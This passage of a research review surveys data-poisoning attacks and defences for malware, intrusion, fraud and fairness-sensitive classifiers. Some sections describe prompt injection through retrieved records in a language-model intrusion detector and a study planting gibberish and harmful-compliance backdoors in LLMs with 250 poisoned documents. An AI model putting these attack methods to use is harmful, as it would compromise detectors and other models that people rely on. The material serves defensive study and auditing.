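The compression kept accuracy above 99% but raised the false-positive rate from 0.48% to 0.74%, an increase of about half. That is a serious drawback for a product that needs a rate below 0.1%. The Android version discarded every feature found in fewer than 1% of apps, which removed about a third of the features. This gave little protection by itself, because with 300 poisoned apps the detector still caught only 4% of triggered malware.

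### Newer tests of the attacks and defences

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested several kinds of trigger on LightGBM models, using one dataset from 2018 and another from 2024. They poisoned 1% of the training data, picking harmless files either at random or because they resembled malware. The last column covers all the settings:

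| Trigger values | 2018, random | 2018, malware-like | 2024, random | 2024, malware-like | Poison found by Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 22% | 2% | 84% | 1% | 100% |
| Associated with neither class | 30% | 1% | 85% | 1% | nearly 100% |
| Combined strategy | 53% | 13% | 93% | 28% | under 3% |
| Weakly associated, but found together | 71% | 21% | 89% | 1% | 1–10% |

The other figures measure how much triggered malware the models caught. Severi and colleagues' attacks did far worse on the newer data with randomly chosen files. Choosing malware-like files restored most of the attacks' strength, which supports Tian and colleagues' view that the choice of files matters. The last trigger, which is new, shows that a strong attack on recent data need not be easy to detect. However, each figure is an average of only three runs, and some varied widely between runs.

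Isolation Forest found almost all the rare triggers in this study but none of Tian and colleagues' poisoned Windows files. Utomo and colleagues, like Severi and colleagues, searched only the 32 most important features, and they had many more poisoned files to find. The method therefore seems to depend on the defender searching the right features.

A defender who has data known to be clean can try to repair a poisoned model, and *PBP* (2024) proposes a method for malware classifiers. Such data is expensive in security because experts must check it. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested an existing repair method on a neural network that detects botnet traffic. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, but 1% was not enough to stop the attack.

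One proposed defence needs no clean data. It groups harmless samples by their most important features, then gradually separates the suspicious groups from the rest. It works with both tree models and neural networks, and it reduced attack success by up to 90% in tests on malware and network traffic. However, it assumes that attackers use important features, but the triggers that Tian and colleagues found most effective came from sparse ranges and did not need to lean towards either class.

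### From feature vectors to working files

Most of the Windows results above, including all those in the study by Utomo and colleagues, come from edited feature vectors. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) says backdoors are harder to plant in malware detectors than in image classifiers, partly because the malware must still work with the trigger added.

Severi and colleagues built a tool that adds triggers to Windows programs, and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files for each of their two models. It could not add the trigger to every file, mostly because some were already too large. All the harmless programs it changed kept their harmless label in a sandbox, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still behaved maliciously. They estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of harmless files and 47% of malware.

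Tian and colleagues did better, partly because their trigger did not require a particular file size. In a sandbox, 88 of the 100 harmless Windows programs they altered and 81 of the 100 malicious ones still behaved as expected. All 200 of the Android apps they altered still worked. These checks show that the triggers can exist in real files, although the Windows samples were small. An attacker writing new software could also design it around the trigger from the start.

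In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out a complete attack using real Windows files. Their targets were two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes and receive further training on new files. The attacker can submit files to the existing detector and see its scores, but knows nothing else about it. Xin and colleagues altered harmless programs until the detector scored them as likely malware, then added a trigger. When the detector later trained on these programs with their correct label, the trigger was the easiest feature to link to that label. This extends the principle of poisoning unusual files by making files unusual instead of searching for unusual ones.

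With 1% of the training files poisoned, one network caught 27% to 35% of triggered malware on average, compared with 95% when the attacker added only the trigger. The other network still caught 86%, but it caught less than 1% when Xin and colleagues combined their method with a stronger published trigger. They tested three defences on the first network. One failed to recognise triggered inputs, and another raised the share of triggered malware caught only from 5% to 11%. The third found none of the 320 poisoned files and cut accuracy on ordinary files to 56%.

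The evidence that these files would work is incomplete. Xin and colleagues confirmed that 1,000 altered programs of each of two types had a valid structure, but they did not run them. They also submitted 100 of each type to VirusTotal, where five or more antivirus products flagged only 1%. However, the files averaged about half a detection each, so the labelling rule that Joyce and colleagues used, which discards files with one to four detections, could remove some of the poisoned files before training.

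## How does poison enter through labels and live data feeds?

Some attacks make training labels wrong, unlike clean-label backdoors, which work even when every label is correct. The attacker needs no access to the company that trains the detector, because that company usually gets its labels from outside, along with a steady feed of new files that anyone can add to.

### Why detectors borrow their labels

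Because new files arrive too fast to check by hand, many builders of malware detectors use antivirus products to label them, as Joyce and colleagues did. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* traces the labels of several well-known datasets. One from Microsoft used a single company's verdicts. EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024, used results from VirusTotal, and BODMAS took most of its malware family names from several antivirus companies. VirusTotal's subscribers can download the files that users upload, together with the verdicts, so an attacker's file can reach a training set with a label from reputable products.

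This arrangement works only if antivirus engines and learned detectors respond to roughly the same properties of a file, and they often don't. Engines still rely heavily on signatures, which are byte patterns known from earlier malware, and one match can be enough for a verdict of "malicious". A learned detector combines evidence from much more of the file. Suppose changing ten bytes of a one-megabyte program breaks the only signature that matches it. The engine's verdict flips to "harmless", but the detector's byte-frequency features each change by at most ten parts in a million. An engine can also label a harmless program "malicious" because a few of its bytes match a signature, even though those bytes barely affect the detector's features.

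The result is two files with nearly identical features and opposite labels. An attacker who uploads enough mislabelled near-copies can determine which label the model learns for such files. If a training set has 20 correctly labelled files that closely resemble a program, and an attacker uploads 100 near-copies of that program that get the opposite label, five-sixths of the labels on such files are wrong. A model that fits its training data well will then probably misclassify the program. Few other files have similar features, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

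### Letting malware through and defaming harmless software

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested an attack of this kind, called Bi-Iocane. The attacker can submit files to antivirus engines and read the verdicts, but knows nothing about the detector that will later train on those verdicts. When altered copies of a malicious program get the label "harmless", the detector lets the original through. The paper calls this evasion, although the original malware stays unchanged and needs no trigger. The attacker can also use the method for defamation, in which altered copies of a harmless program get the label "malicious" and the detector then blocks the original.

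It was easy to change the verdict of one engine at a time. Across 13 engines, the researchers got an average of 91% of malicious files labeled harmless. They also got ten of the engines to label harmless files malicious, with an average success rate of 86%, but found no way to do this for the other three.

The main experiment used 241,070 Windows files, with the 13 engines standing in for VirusTotal. A file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines passed it. Eight detectors then trained on the poisoned data. They used very different features, including byte statistics, program instructions and pictures of files. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that every detector had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the share of targets that the detectors got wrong afterwards, averaged over all eight:

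| Poisoned files per target | Share of training set per target | Malware let through | Harmless programs blocked | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.08% |

The figure of 0.06% applies to each target. The researchers poisoned the data for all 60 targets at once, so poisoned files made up about 3.7% of the training set. They attacked only two programs individually, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 0.06% of the training set poisoned, all eight detectors misclassified both. That supports the low figure, but two programs are a small sample.

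Routine tests would not have revealed the attack. The detectors' average F1 on ordinary files was 97.4% both before and after the attack on the 60 targets. Six published defences didn't help much. Five discarded the most suspicious 5% of files in each class, which would have removed all the poison if they had picked the right files. Even with the strongest defence, the detectors misclassified 82.14% of the targets. Most of these defences look for training samples that stand out, but the poisoned samples closely resemble the programs they copy.

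The researchers also tried the real VirusTotal, with less complete results. After they altered 30 harmless files, the average number of engines flagging each one rose from 0 to 25.9. That exceeds both the five detections that Joyce and colleagues required for a "malicious" label and the ten or so that the paper describes as common. With 30 malicious files, the average fell only from 52.4 to 29.4, so a dataset builder would still have labelled a typical one as malware. The test therefore shows that an attacker can get false "malicious" labels from the real service, but it doesn't show the same for false "harmless" labels. The researchers trained no detector on the VirusTotal results, and in the controlled experiment they assumed that the poisoned files would enter the training set.

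An earlier attack on Android detectors worked only by getting harmless apps labelled as malicious. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added small malicious patterns to these apps so that antivirus engines would flag them. Poisoning as little as 1% of the samples made several kinds of model unusable. According to *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, that attack depends on a part of the app that engines scan but common feature extractors ignore, so a detector that read the whole app might resist it. Bi-Iocane doesn't depend on extractors ignoring part of the app.

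*Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends recording where each file came from, limiting the number of near-identical files, and running doubtful files in a sandbox, but it tested none of these measures. The table suggests that limiting near-identical files would help, but the limit would have to be strict, since even five per target misled the detectors more than half the time. Waiting before the final scan, as Joyce and colleagues did for 30 days, would help only if the engines corrected their verdicts in the meantime.

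### Continuous retraining

A detector that retrains on incoming files gives an attacker repeated chances to get poison in. The experiment by Dolejš and colleagues with disguised malware labelled "harmless" covered a single round of such retraining. The table compares two versions of the attack with the original detector. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one:

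| Training data | Poisoned share | Threshold | Malware missed per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 harmless files | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.60 | 53 | 32 | 0.9922 |
| Lightly altered malware added | 2.85% | 0.79 | 140 | 9 | 0.9918 |
| Heavily altered malware added | 6.73% | 0.70 | 69 | 20 | 0.9922 |

The lightly altered files caused recall to drop from 94.7% to 86.0%, but this drop overstates the harm because much of it came from the higher threshold. That threshold also cut the false-positive rate from 3.2% to 0.92%, and a lower one would probably have recovered most of the lost recall. However, AUC averages over all thresholds, while a product uses only those with very few false alarms, so a model can get worse in that range without much effect on AUC.

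The threshold probably rose because of the false labels. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If some of the supposedly harmless files used to set the threshold are really malware, their high scores count as false alarms, and the threshold has to rise to meet that target. A company that sets its threshold automatically from poisoned data would deploy the worse threshold, but it could avoid much of the loss by using a small set of carefully checked files instead.

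The attack failed when the labels were correct, so it depends on someone or something mislabelling the files. That is harder to achieve for the most damaging files, which were only lightly altered. Light alterations changed the verdict of the attacker's own practice model on only 2.9% of the malware, compared with 50.8% for heavy ones. The experiment assumed the false labels, but Bi-Iocane suggests one way an attacker might get them.

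Dolejš and colleagues also built a filter to check files before they enter the training set. Its three models examine a file's byte frequencies, its strings and libraries, and its structure. The filter admits a file only if all three models agree on its label. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, and the structural model alone stopped 94.2%. They say the structural model also detects the alterations used in the lighter attack, but give no rate for those files.

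The filter also kept only 84.5% of the clean data. If 560,000 clean files arrived in a day, it would reject about 87,000, far too many to check by hand. The rejected files are unlikely to be a random sample, because the filter rejects files on which the three models disagree. They are likely to include new kinds of malware and unusual legitimate programs, which a detector needs to train on to keep up with drift. A strict filter could therefore protect the training data from poison while making it less representative.

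### Poisoned records in a language-model detector

Some newer intrusion detectors use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a large language model looks up similar past cases before it classifies new traffic. This gives an attacker who can add records to the database of past cases another way to poison the detector. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to be retrained, since a false record can affect the next decision that retrieves it. Such databases may take in threat reports from outside feeds or records shared between security teams.

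Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested a detector with a database of 2,000 labelled traffic records. For each new case, the language model received the five most similar records and chose between normal traffic and nine types of attack. The researchers poisoned the database with descriptions of attacks relabelled as normal traffic. Their defence moved a record down the list if its content looked more typical of another class than of its stated label. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the ten classes:

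| Poisoning rate | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The defence made no real difference at 5% and worsened results at 10% and above, possibly because it also pushed useful records out of the top five. Apurba and colleagues present the results as "recovery", with the defended detector keeping 57% of its original score at 30% poisoning, but the undefended detector kept 62%.

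The detector was also weak to begin with. On the same queries, the conventional tree model XGBoost scored 0.678. In a separate test, the five retrieved records included one of the correct class in only 19% of cases. A detector that seldom finds the right records may react to poison differently from one that usually does, so these figures are weak evidence of how a better system would react.

Adding one or two false records had no effect on the score. Apurba and colleagues attribute this to the clean records among the five, which would outweigh a false one. The false records may also have rarely come up. The test measured average performance over 499 queries, but a real attacker might care about one kind of traffic and place several false records close to it. Bi-Iocane did most damage this way, by surrounding chosen targets with mislabelled near-copies.

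A retrieved record can also contain instructions addressed to the language model, an attack known as prompt injection. When the model received five records, one of them with such instructions, the attack changed its answer to the one the attacker wanted in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases. When it received only the altered record, the rate was 35% to 55%. The defence only reorders records, so it had no effect when there was just one.

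### How many documents does it take to poison a language model?

Language models can also pick up poison from their training text, much of which comes from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how much poison this takes. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The poison planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

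The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave existing chat models further training. The backdoor made these models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

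This result does not show that 250 files are enough to poison any security model, because Souly and colleagues tested no malware detector, spam filter or intrusion detector. They also did not check whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a usable product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. News coverage has sometimes gone further. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) presented the result as a warning for business security in general.

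Whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough probably depends on how much clean data contradicts them. If a trigger never occurs in clean data, adding more clean data doesn't contradict it. This fits the finding by Tian and colleagues that a handful of files can create a backdoor in sparse features. But if a word already occurs in clean data, the poison has to outweigh those occurrences. In the earlier spam example, 19 messages were enough to make a word count towards spam. With ten times as much mail and the same word frequencies, the attacker would need 184.

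Anthropic also points out that the number of poisoned documents needed was rarely the main obstacle. Attackers first have to get their material into the training data, and anyone who could guarantee that one web page is included could make that page longer. Security models are more exposed to this because they are supposed to train on files that attackers have written.

### Has this happened outside laboratories?

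In the clearest case, on 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three legitimate programs as malware, among them a Brother printer installer and an Epson service. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, wrote that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The company then traced the error to hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of antivirus signatures, which someone had fed to its automated systems on 6 March.

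The same researchers gave more detail in a talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013). They counted about 300 such files in March and April, followed by some 2,000 junk files from late April onwards. Many antivirus companies shared the files with one another and added detections for them. One partner copied a faulty Microsoft signature and so repeated the false alarm. Two of the files turned up in a collection that the testing firm AV-Test used to evaluate antivirus products.

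This was defamation through a label supply chain, and it affected real customers. It is less clearly a case of feature poisoning. Microsoft's system classified files and wrote signatures automatically, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether a learned model gave any feature the wrong weight. A learned detector that took its labels from these companies would still have received the same false verdicts.

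Who was behind such attacks remains disputed. Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported for Reuters that two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of tricking competitors into flagging harmless files. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. Dark Reading's *Reuters* puts the peak of the alleged activity between 2009 and 2013. The former employees said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly because he believed rivals were copying his software.

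Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that it had also suffered false alarms in 2012, after someone uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and that nobody had established who was responsible. According to IT Pro's *Kaspersky allegations*, AVG and Microsoft had described a campaign of planted false positives before the Reuters report, but had not named a culprit. The public evidence against Kaspersky Lab therefore consists of claims by two unnamed people.

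The weakness they described is much better documented, because Kaspersky Lab had demonstrated it openly in 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) quotes the Reuters account, in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product flagged them. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. Kaspersky Lab said there were 20 files. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had run a similar test, sending slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory. Seven products flagged them at first, and about half of all products did a week later. He doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone, since companies that analysed files themselves would not have been fooled.

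These experiments matter for any dataset that counts antivirus verdicts as votes. If companies copy one another, 14 detections may be one company's mistake and 13 copies of it. Joyce and colleagues counted only unrelated products, which avoids counting engines that share technology as separate votes, but a company that copies a competitor's verdict would still add a vote.

MITRE ATLAS (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a later case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many nearly identical samples uploaded within a short time. PromptRiskDB dates the incident to 2020. AVID (2023), which also copies the record, adds that someone had used a tool to produce mutated versions of one file.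 Some of these versions could not run, but they still received the ransomware family's name.

That is good evidence that altered files can enter a shared collection in bulk and get a misleading label, but it doesn't show that any detector made worse decisions as a result. The uploader's purpose is also unknown, and someone testing a tool could have left the same traces.

The same catalogue has a clearer example of damage through a live feed, though not in a security product. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users. A group of them fed it racist and offensive language, and it began repeating it to other people. Anyone could see the damage in Tay's messages, whereas a poisoned malware detector may misclassify only one program.

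Even a company with full access to its own records may struggle to confirm such an attack. After the 2013 incidents, Batchelder and Jia searched the previous three months for signs that someone had used Microsoft's products against a chosen program. They found six suspicious events, none conclusive. Most companies have probably never looked, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

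## Can poisoning be aimed at one group?

The attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* targeted individual programs. An attacker can also target a whole group, such as the programs of small publishers, the customers of one bank or the variants of one malware family. Such an attack may barely change overall accuracy. If a group makes up 2% of all records and its error rate rises from 5% to 55%, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point.

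### Early attacks on fairness

Until 2020, research on poisoning mostly measured lost accuracy. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, instead searched for training records that would widen the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. They tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset of about 6,000 offenders in Florida that records who was rearrested within two years. Accuracy fell only modestly. But when the attacker had similar data and no access to the model or its training set, the results became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20%, and accuracy dropped enough to reveal the attack. Poison designed for logistic regression also had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

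One possible defence is to make the training procedure equalise outcomes or errors between groups. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) found that this can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning. The poison mainly distorts the minority group's data, and the procedure then lowers overall accuracy to keep the groups equal. The majority group lost the most accuracy, and a stricter fairness requirement made the model less robust. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) combined attacks on accuracy and fairness in one framework.

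*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposed two more attacks. The anchoring attack places mislabelled records right next to real ones from the same group. The other attack uses records chosen to make the model's score correlate as closely as possible with group membership.

### A proof for naive Bayes

Chan and Tong proved that, for one kind of model, such an attack can make group membership the only thing that counts. Write s for a record's group and y for its class, both 0 or 1, and x₁ to x_K for its other features. A naive Bayes classifier chooses the class with the higher score:

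score(y) = P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × P(X₁ = x₁ | Y = y) × … × P(X_K = x_K | Y = y)

The attacker adds records whose class always matches their group, so group 1 gets label 1 and group 0 gets label 0. For any record from group s, the odds of class s against the other class are then a product of these ratios:

- **Class ratio**, P(Y = s) / P(Y = 1 − s). This equals 1, because the attacker adds enough records of each kind to make the classes equally common.
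- **Group ratio**, P(S = s | Y = s) / P(S = s | Y = 1 − s). This grows without limit. The poison fills class s with members of group s and fills the other class with everyone else.
- **Feature ratios**, P(Xᵢ = xᵢ | Y = s) / P(Xᵢ = xᵢ | Y = 1 − s). These approach 1 if the attacker draws the other features at random in the same way for both classes, because the poison eventually swamps any real difference.

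With enough poison, the product exceeds 1 for every record, and the model predicts the class from the group alone. The statistical parity difference and the equalised odds difference (EOD) then both reach their maximum of 1.

The guarantee assumes unlimited poisoned data, and the proof doesn't establish how much would be enough. The model must also receive group membership as a feature, because otherwise the score doesn't include the group ratio. A proxy for group membership might have a similar effect, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

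Poisoning can make one group look riskier and another look safer. Suppose a fraud model learns from 1,000 flagged and 1,000 cleared payments, and group A accounts for 300 of each. The likelihood ratio for A, P(A | flagged) / P(A | cleared), is 0.3/0.3 = 1, so belonging to A is not evidence for or against fraud. An attacker then adds 100 flagged records from A and 100 cleared records from the other group. The ratio for A rises to (400/1,100) / (300/1,100) = 1.33, while the ratio for the other group falls from 1 to 0.875.

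That shift is modest, and another feature can outweigh it. Suppose a verified address appears in 200 of the original flagged records and 800 of the cleared ones, a ratio of 0.25, and in half the poisoned records in each class. After the first 200 poisoned records, a payment from A with a verified address has odds of 1.33 × 0.29 = 0.39, so the model still clears it. The model starts to flag such payments only after about 433 poisoned records in each class, or 30% of the enlarged training set. By then the group ratio has risen to 2.44 and the address ratio has weakened to 0.41.

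The attacker can harm A with the 100 flagged records alone. The group ratio is then 1.21, but flagged records are 1.1 times as common as cleared ones, so the product is again 1.33. Adding the cleared records keeps the classes balanced and favours the other group.

### The cost in accuracy

For their experiments, Chan and Tong replaced random records with real ones. Their attack trains a stand-in model, finds records for which its prediction doesn't match the group, and adds copies labelled to match. The attacker has the training data and chooses the labels. They tested it with gender as the group on German credit records (800), a survey of drug use (1,500) and COMPAS (5,771), adding up to as many poisoned records as there were clean ones. The table shows the results at that maximum. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and then the change in EOD:

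| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 / +0.45 | −40.5 / +0.83 | −41.9 / +0.78 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 / +0.83 | −24.4 / +0.83 | −28.1 / +0.77 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 / +0.77 | −20.5 / +0.73 | −30.6 / +0.78 |
| k-nearest neighbours | −18.5 / +0.32 | −24.9 / +0.75 | −4.4 / +0.16 |

The EOD reached 1 in four of the twelve settings. At this budget the attack did not preserve overall performance, although Chan and Tong describe it as doing so. Eleven of the twelve models lost more than 18 points of accuracy, which any routine check would catch. A version of the older anchoring attack was subtler. With the same number of poisoned records, it lowered logistic regression's accuracy on the German credit data by 6.5 points and raised the EOD by 0.37.

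Much of this loss is unavoidable when the groups are large. Based on the class shares in the three datasets, a model that predicted the class from gender alone would be right for only 51% to 62% of the records. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must accept a smaller gap or target a smaller group.

### Subpopulation attacks

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who defines a group by its features and adds wrongly labelled records that resemble its members. The model then misclassifies ordinary members of the group, without the attacker having to add a trigger to them. The attacker doesn't have the training set, only similar data. Jagielski and colleagues measured the rise in the group's error rate (target damage) and the rise in everyone else's (collateral damage).

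Some groups shared recorded traits, and others were clusters of records that a neural network represents in similar ways. The clusters were usually easier to attack. In one experiment, adding 126 mislabelled pictures to a training set of 25,000 raised the error rate for one cluster by 74 percentage points. Across the five worst-hit clusters in that experiment, collateral damage to other records averaged 1.3 points.

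Attacks also worked against groups defined by recorded traits. In census data used to predict income, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, although the attack took twice as many poisoned records as there were real ones from that group. In a set of face photographs, accuracy for one group defined by age and ethnicity fell from 100% to 60%. That model received only pixels, so an attack can succeed without the explicit group feature that Chan and Tong's proof requires.

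The amount of poison needed to attack a group varies widely. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) reports attacks on linear classifiers that targeted thousands of groups in synthetic and census data. Groups were easier to attack when a model could misclassify them without making many errors elsewhere, and a group's size did not predict the difficulty. In one dataset with well-separated classes, the poison needed ranged from about 5% to almost 36% of the training set.

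Larger neural networks seem to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they can learn a separate rule for each group. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped two-thirds of the labels in a group of 314 online comments. Accuracy on that group fell by 2 percentage points for the smallest language model they tested and by 82 points for a larger one. For groups of about 3% of the training set, the largest drop in accuracy was around 80 points when the data listed the group's traits explicitly. When the model had to infer those traits, the largest drop was 35 points for text and 25 for pictures. Many security models also use explicit lists of features, so they may be closer to the first case.

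### Why some models cannot defend themselves

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no defence can protect certain models. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The data consist of k groups that do not overlap, and the model can tell which group a record belongs to.
- There are two classes, and the model gives every member of a group the same one.
- The model chooses that class using only the labels within the group, and makes as few errors on them as possible. In effect, it takes a majority vote.

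The attacker copies the records of the smallest group and reverses the labels on the copies. The group then has equal numbers of both labels, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. One more false record would break the tie. The smallest of k groups holds at most n/k of the n training records, so the attack needs at most about n/k false records.

Poisoning aimed at one group often needs far fewer poisoned records than the general limit. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records in five groups, and the smallest group makes up 1% of the population. The general limit is 200 poisoned records, but a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten records from the smallest group and very rarely more than 20. According to Jagielski and colleagues, the chance that 20 poisoned records are enough is over 99.3%. Gupta and colleagues extended the argument to label-flipping attacks on any group, not only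 the smallest.

Real models fit these assumptions only loosely. A lost majority vote would reduce a group's accuracy to 0%, but none of the groups that Jagielski and colleagues attacked fell that far. The theorem also implies that the smallest group is the easiest to poison, yet the smallest groups that Gupta and colleagues attacked were the hardest, apparently because the networks didn't treat them as units. The theorem covers only automatic defences, and a person who checks a sample of the group's labels adds information that the poisoned data lack.

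Existing automatic defences gave mixed results. One defence, TRIM, discards the records that a model fits worst. Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of records to discard. It eliminated the damage to one group of faces, but even with that help it increased the damage to another from 24 to 26 points. A second method found every poisoned face in one test but discarded a quarter of the training set along with them, so the damage fell only from 22 to 19 points.

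### Would this work against a security system?

None of these experiments on fairness and subpopulations used data on malware, network traffic or payment fraud. The credit data resemble fraud-scoring data, the COMPAS data come from criminal justice, and the online comments were used to test toxicity detection, which is a kind of filtering. Rose and colleagues mention malware detection and spam filtering as reasons to study the problem, but tested neither.

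The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes one closer precedent, in which Sasaki and colleagues poisoned a detector so that it would pass one whole family of malware as harmless. They assumed an unrealistically strong attacker who fully knew the training data and algorithm and could change both features and labels. According to the survey, a defender who checked each family separately would detect such an attack much more easily.

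Whether anyone could insert the necessary records depends on the system. A rival might turn a malware detector against all of a small publisher's products with mislabelled near-copies, the method Bi-Iocane uses, but the published tests covered only individual programs.

In fraud scoring, outsiders write the claims but investigators decide the labels. Even so, fraudsters who imitate the circumstances of one group supply half of the poison in the worked example, which consists of correctly labelled, flagged records from A. That half alone raised the odds for A to 1.33. Fraudsters would normally do this by accident, since they want their claims to succeed, while a deliberate attacker would have to get caught repeatedly.

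Insiders have more power. Solans and colleagues point out that a developer could choose training data in a discriminatory way. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed credit decisions.

Joint training gives outsiders a similar opportunity. In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) consider banks that each train a model on their own customers and send it to a server, which averages the models. A dishonest bank can send a model that treats groups very differently but is about as accurate as the others, so an accuracy check will accept it. Trivedi and colleagues propose weighting each bank's model by η − F, where F is the model's gap in recall between groups and η is a constant slightly above 1.

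With η = 1.01 and three banks whose gaps are 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the first bank gets 9% of the weight instead of a third. However, the banks calculate their own gaps, so the first could get 39% by falsely reporting a gap of zero. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume honest reports. They also found that the method gives no protection when the honest banks' models are already unfair.

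Monitoring errors by group would expose many of these attacks. Suppose a publisher's programs make up 1% of harmless files, and the false-positive rate on them rises from 1% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.19%, so the attack is much easier to see in the publisher's own rate. But the defender has to be monitoring that publisher, and an attacker can choose a group that nobody tracks. Rose and colleagues got 4,338 groups from the census data by combining at most three traits. Checking all of them with a test that wrongly flags 1% of groups would produce about 43 false alarms.

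The labels used for monitoring must also come from a source the attacker can't reach. If the test files carry the same false "malicious" labels as the training files, blocking the publisher's programs will count as correct. A real gap can also arise by accident, so it doesn't prove an attack. Retraining without the newest records can show whether they caused the gap, but not whether anyone intended it.

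## How are features audited for skew and tampering?

The same audit can check for both accidental skew and deliberate tampering. The steps below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, starting with the least. The first three need only the data, and the rest also need the trained model.

| Step | Can detect | Misses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each feature's source and who can change it | Features under an outsider's control | Whether the model uses them | Records of how the company collects samples and computes features |
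| 2. Compare its values by class, source, date and group | Classes that come from different places or periods, and bursts of similar samples | A few poisoned samples among many clean ones | Source, date and group of every sample |
| 3. Test how well it predicts the label alone | Possible shortcuts | Shortcuts that combine several features | Trustworthy labels |
| 4. Permute it, or remove it and retrain | Whether the model depends on it | Shortcuts that have substitutes | The model and its full training set |
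| 5. Measure errors by group and on later data | Unequal errors and inflated scores | Groups nobody recorded, and backdoors whose trigger is absent from the test | New samples with checked labels |
| 6. Trace bad decisions to training samples | The samples or batch responsible | Bad decisions nobody has noticed, and anyone's intent | Stored training samples with their history |

### Sources and distributions

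The auditor first lists who sets each feature's value and how easily an outsider can change it. A malware author can easily change some features, such as a file's size, but a valid digital signature normally requires a certificate from a company that checks the applicant's identity. A fraud model uses both details that applicants type in and facts that the bank records, such as the age of an account. The list should also show where the labels came from, including which antivirus products supplied the malware labels and when.

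The auditor next compares each feature's values across classes, sources, dates and groups. Counting the AndroZoo apps by store, for example, would have shown that most of the harmless apps came from different stores than most of the malware. With many features, some differences will arise by chance, so the auditor should confirm each one on data reserved for that check.

Comparing data from different dates can also reveal tampering. McAfee's researchers found the mutated ransomware samples on VirusTotal because reports of one family suddenly rose. But the attack by Tian and colleagues used 30 poisoned programs among 300,000 harmless ones, which would hardly change any average. An auditor would do better to look for unexpected files in the sparse ranges of feature values that their attack exploited.

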